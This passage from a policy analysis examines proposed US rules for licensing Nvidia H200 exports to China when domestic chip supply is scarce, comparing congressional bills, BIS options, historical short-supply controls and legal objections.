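Under the bill, Congress would have little power to stop a sale. The version the House committee approved lets Congress block a licence by joint resolution, but the president can veto it. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, writes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the law on which the bill is modelled, and none has stopped a sale. Committees have had more influence over arms sales through private talks, because the State Department usually delays a sale when a senior member objects.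 Khawam doubts that an administration opposed to the bill would cooperate in the same way. The committees would still receive a written supply analysis for each licence. BIS does not appear to have published one for any of the 2026 approvals.

The bill would also end existing licences for these chips and require BIS to deny new ones until 14 days after the administration sends Congress a strategy for AI competition with China. After that, Nvidia could apply again to sell H200s, because their TPP is below the bill's limit of 21,000 and their performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) is about 19.4, below the limit of 21. BIS would still have to deny all applications for Blackwell-class chips.

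The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. By early December, leaders of both chambers had agreed to add it to the defence bill for fiscal 2027, and Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill when Eastland reported this.

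Accounts of the final text differ. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland described a ban of at least 18 months. Both could be right if the ban has no end date but BIS can change the technical limits after 18 months, as the original House text allowed.

### A cap tied to current output

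The existing 50 percent cap counts all American sales since a chip's launch. BIS could instead limit each quarter's exports to a share of the exporter's American deliveries in the previous quarter. For this, it would need only the shipment records of Nvidia and the server makers that resell its chips.

Which chips BIS counts would matter more than the percentage. Worldwide sales of H100s and H200s were 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. If BIS kept the 50 percent ratio and counted only sales of the same model, Nvidia could have exported at most 11,500 H200s in the next quarter. At that rate the Chinese order would take more than two years to fill.

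BIS would do better to count all of Nvidia's advanced chips and measure them by the scarcest part they share. Suppose that part is memory, and Nvidia delivers a million B200s, containing eight million memory stacks, to American users in one quarter. With a cap of 5 percent, Nvidia could use 400,000 stacks in exports the next quarter, enough for about 67,000 H200s, and the Chinese company would receive its order over two quarters.

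That cap would limit the loss but not prevent it, because those 400,000 stacks could have gone into 50,000 B200s. Nvidia could also raise its allowance by bringing American deliveries forward by a few weeks.

### Licences for chips already in stock

BIS could license only chips finished before a fixed date and list them by serial number. It would then not have to estimate what a factory would otherwise have made. It would need Nvidia's stock records and the packager's completion dates. The laboratory that already tests a sample of each shipment could check the date marked on the chips.

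Nvidia's reported stock in late 2025 would have been enough to fill all the licences it held by May 2026, so this rule would probably have blocked only later chips, including those Nvidia made after restarting production in March.

Nvidia could still replace the exported stock with new chips for its Gulf customers. BIS could make the licence conditional on Nvidia starting no new H200 wafers for a year without its consent, though Gulf customers would then bear part of the burden. BIS would also have to keep the cut-off date fixed, because Nvidia could profit from making too many chips now if it expected a later date.

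Exporters lose little, because American customers have mostly stopped buying these chips. The Chinese company would get its 100,000 H200s but could not count on buying more.

### Regular reports and a confidential auditor

BIS could extend the foundries' quarterly reports, which leave out Nvidia and its main rivals, to cover all chip designers, and require similar reports from memory makers and packagers. The reports would be most useful if they included what each customer requested and what the supplier offered. IFP suggests asking TSMC how much capacity it has at the H200's node, how much of it will move to newer nodes within 24 months, and whether H200 orders affect that schedule.

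With reports due a month after each quarter, BIS would usually see a shift of wafers from AMD to Nvidia before Nvidia finished the 100,000 H200s. The reports would not show whether the Chinese order caused the shift.

Customers would have reason to inflate their requests once they knew BIS was reading them. Suppliers would also have to disclose the orders of Japanese and European companies that had nothing to do with the sale, and those companies might worry that the US government would use the information in trade talks.

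An independent auditor could read the same records and give BIS only an estimate of the American-bound chips lost. The auditor would sign confidentiality agreements with Nvidia, AMD, TSMC and the memory makers, then compare their production plans from before and after the Chinese order. Nvidia and AMD would not see each other's plans, which would remove the antitrust risk. BIS has used outside monitors before. In 2018 it made the Chinese telecoms company ZTE pay for a compliance coordinator who reported to the bureau, although that monitor dealt with illegal sales, not production.

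The auditor would still depend on written plans, and companies could make the important decisions before writing them. TSMC and the Korean memory makers would have to agree to take part. Nvidia would presumably pay for the audit, so BIS should choose the auditor. The fee would be very small compared with a $2.7 billion sale, but the audit could add months to the review.

### Refusal while inputs are scarce

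The simplest rule would be for BIS to publish a list of scarce inputs, such as HBM3E or CoWoS packaging, and refuse licences for any chip that uses a listed input. BIS would need evidence only about the market. For example, it could add an input to the list when suppliers' quoted delivery times exceeded normal production time by three months for two quarters running, and remove it when the gap closed.

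Nvidia could not use paperwork to get the 100,000 H200s past this rule. The weak point would be the list, because officials who favoured exports could decline to add HBM to it and officials who opposed them could leave it there indefinitely. SK Hynix expects a general memory shortage through 2030, so an accurate list might amount to a ban lasting several years.

This rule would be the most expensive for Nvidia and its Chinese customer. Unless BIS exempted old stock, it would also block sales that do not reduce supply for American users. The memory freed by a refusal might also go to a buyer in Japan rather than an American one.

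The table shows how each rule would treat the 100,000 H200s, depending on where they came from.

| Rule | Old stock that no American ordered | Parts Nvidia had planned to use in American customers' Blackwells | Parts that AMD wanted for American customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 certification | Allowed | Barred, if American orders are late | Barred only for foundry capacity, and hard to detect |
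| GAIN AI Act | Barred if Nvidia has a Blackwell backlog | Barred | Barred if Nvidia has a backlog; otherwise probably allowed |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Allowed if BIS certifies | Depends on BIS's analysis | Depends on BIS's analysis |
| Cap on current output | Allowed up to the cap | Allowed up to the cap | Allowed up to the cap |
| Stock-only licences | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Supplier reports | Allowed | Evidence for BIS, but no automatic refusal | Evidence for BIS, but no automatic refusal |
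| Confidential auditor | Allowed | Likely to be detected | Detected if AMD and TSMC open their books |
| Refusal while inputs are scarce | Barred unless exempt | Barred | Barred |

Licensing only chips already in stock leads to the right decision in all three cases and requires the least evidence, but BIS would be unable to approve any new production for China, even in a year when factories had spare capacity.

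### Older American controls on scarce goods

For decades Congress let the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods because they were scarce at home. The Export Administration Act of 1979 listed protecting domestic supply as a purpose of export controls, alongside national security and foreign policy. Part 754 of the export regulations, "Short Supply Controls", contains what is left of that system.

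Most of the rules in part 754 avoided measuring scarcity case by case. For unprocessed western red cedar from public land, the decision depends mainly on where the tree grew and when the owner signed the harvest contract. Until Congress lifted the ban on crude oil exports in 2015, a company that wanted to exchange American crude for foreign oil had to show, among other things, that reasons beyond its control kept it from reasonably selling the crude in the United States. This resembled a right of first refusal, except that the exporter had to prove the lack of buyers.

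The section on scrap metal has the most developed test. An industry that uses scrap can petition Commerce to monitor or restrict exports, and Commerce then considers four main questions:

1. Have exports risen significantly relative to domestic supply and demand?
2. Has the domestic price risen significantly, or is there a shortage?
3. Are exports at least as important as any other cause of the price rise or shortage?
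4. Has the price rise or shortage harmed the economy or an industry, or might it?

Commerce can answer these questions largely from price and trade statistics, without seeing any company's order book. But H200 exports would almost certainly fail on the third question, because American demand is by far the largest cause of the AI chip shortage. In 2004, Commerce rejected a petition from American copper and brass makers over scrap exports.

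Relying on reported orders can go badly wrong. In June 1973, as soybean prices soared, the US Commerce Department required exporters to report their orders. The total appeared to exceed the remaining supply, so the government banned exports on 27 June. Within days it replaced the ban with licences for half of the unfilled soybean contracts. The reported orders probably overstated what buyers would have taken, and chip customers' forecasts may also overstate what they will buy.

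The Defense Production Act lets the government put chosen orders first. Under its priority system, which BIS runs, a government department or an authorised contractor can place a "rated" order, and the supplier must reschedule other work if that is the only way to deliver on time. Of the two ratings, DX takes priority over DO, and both take priority over unrated orders. Officials can rate an order without proving scarcity. Before the government can control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, however, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

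If the US government gave an American order for 50,000 B200s a priority rating under the Defense Production Act, Nvidia would have to put it ahead of Chinese orders for H200s. BIS would need to know only what was ordered and when it was due. But the order would have to serve national defence, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure but probably not an ordinary cloud company's expansion. Nvidia would also have to pass the rating on to its suppliers, and American law does not bind TSMC's plants in Taiwan. South Korea has a voluntary arrangement with the Pentagon on priority deliveries, which might help with memory for defence orders.

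Priority ratings can hurt foreign buyers even without an export ban. In 2021 India's largest vaccine maker, the Serum Institute, complained that it could not get American filters and other supplies because American vaccine makers' rated orders came first.

The government has also used the act to restrict exports directly, as it did in April 2020 when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) limited exports of masks, respirators and medical gloves. FEMA exempted manufacturers with long-standing export contracts if they had distributed at least 80 percent of their American production of the item within the United States over the previous 12 months. This tied the cap to current output, and FEMA could apply it using manufacturers' sales records.

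### Legal grounds for refusing a licence over supply

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced most of the 1979 act but did not keep domestic scarcity as a general purpose of export controls. If BIS refuses a licence because of concerns about domestic supply, it therefore has to justify the refusal on grounds of national security or foreign policy.

The 2018 act requires Commerce to assess how a proposed export would affect the defence industrial base and to deny the export if the harm would be significant. The act's definition of that harm includes reduced availability of an item "produced in the United States" that federal agencies are likely to buy for national security. Most Blackwells come from Taiwan, so they fit this definition poorly. The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act treats the availability of AI chips to Americans as part of the defence industrial base, which would give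 BIS much firmer grounds for denial.

Without that change, BIS could rely on the 2018 act's broader statement that national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. That argument is plausible when an export displaces AI accelerators, and courts rarely review licensing decisions. But the January rule can also protect the supply of chips for phones and games consoles, and the argument is much weaker when an export displaces those.

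### Objections to supply rules

Opponents argue that any such rule would cost American companies sales and help their Chinese rivals. A former congressman who opposes the current bills wrote in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026) that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. ITIF adds that developers who switch to another company's software platform may not want to switch back.

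How much Nvidia would lose depends on whether supply is scarce. If memory is short and BIS refuses the H200 order, Nvidia can put the same memory stacks into Blackwells and sell those, so it loses little revenue. If the chips are surplus stock, Nvidia loses the whole $2.7 billion and American users gain almost nothing. The argument about lost sales is therefore strongest against rules that also block surplus stock, such as the GAIN AI Act's backlog clause. Huawei's growth is weak evidence against supply rules specifically, because Beijing was restricting H200 imports in the same period.

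The former congressman also compares the bills with a 1998 law, which he voted for, that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts. The satellite rules covered sales to allies as well as to China, but the supply tests in both bills apply only to sales to China and other countries of concern. The bills would affect allies indirectly, through demands for their suppliers' order books.

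Allies would have more to fear if the United States extended domestic buyers' right of first refusal to all exports. The United States embargoed soybean exports in 1973, when Japan bought most of its soybeans there. Japan then helped to finance soybean farming in Brazil, which became America's main competitor. In 2020 Canada protested when the White House pressed 3M to stop sending it respirators.

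Howell's CSIS commentary makes the more basic objection that guaranteeing domestic supply is industrial policy, and that export controls should serve only narrow security aims. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, replies that American companies should not have to wait behind customers in countries of concern. That is a reasonable security argument when the shortage affects computing power for AI, since the chip controls are meant to keep American computing power ahead of China's, but it does not justify protecting every chip made on a similar node.

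World Trade Organization rules generally forbid limits on exports, but they make exceptions for temporary limits that relieve a critical shortage of essential products and for security measures. A supply rule that lasted until 2030 would be hard to justify as temporary, so the United States would probably have to defend it as a security measure.
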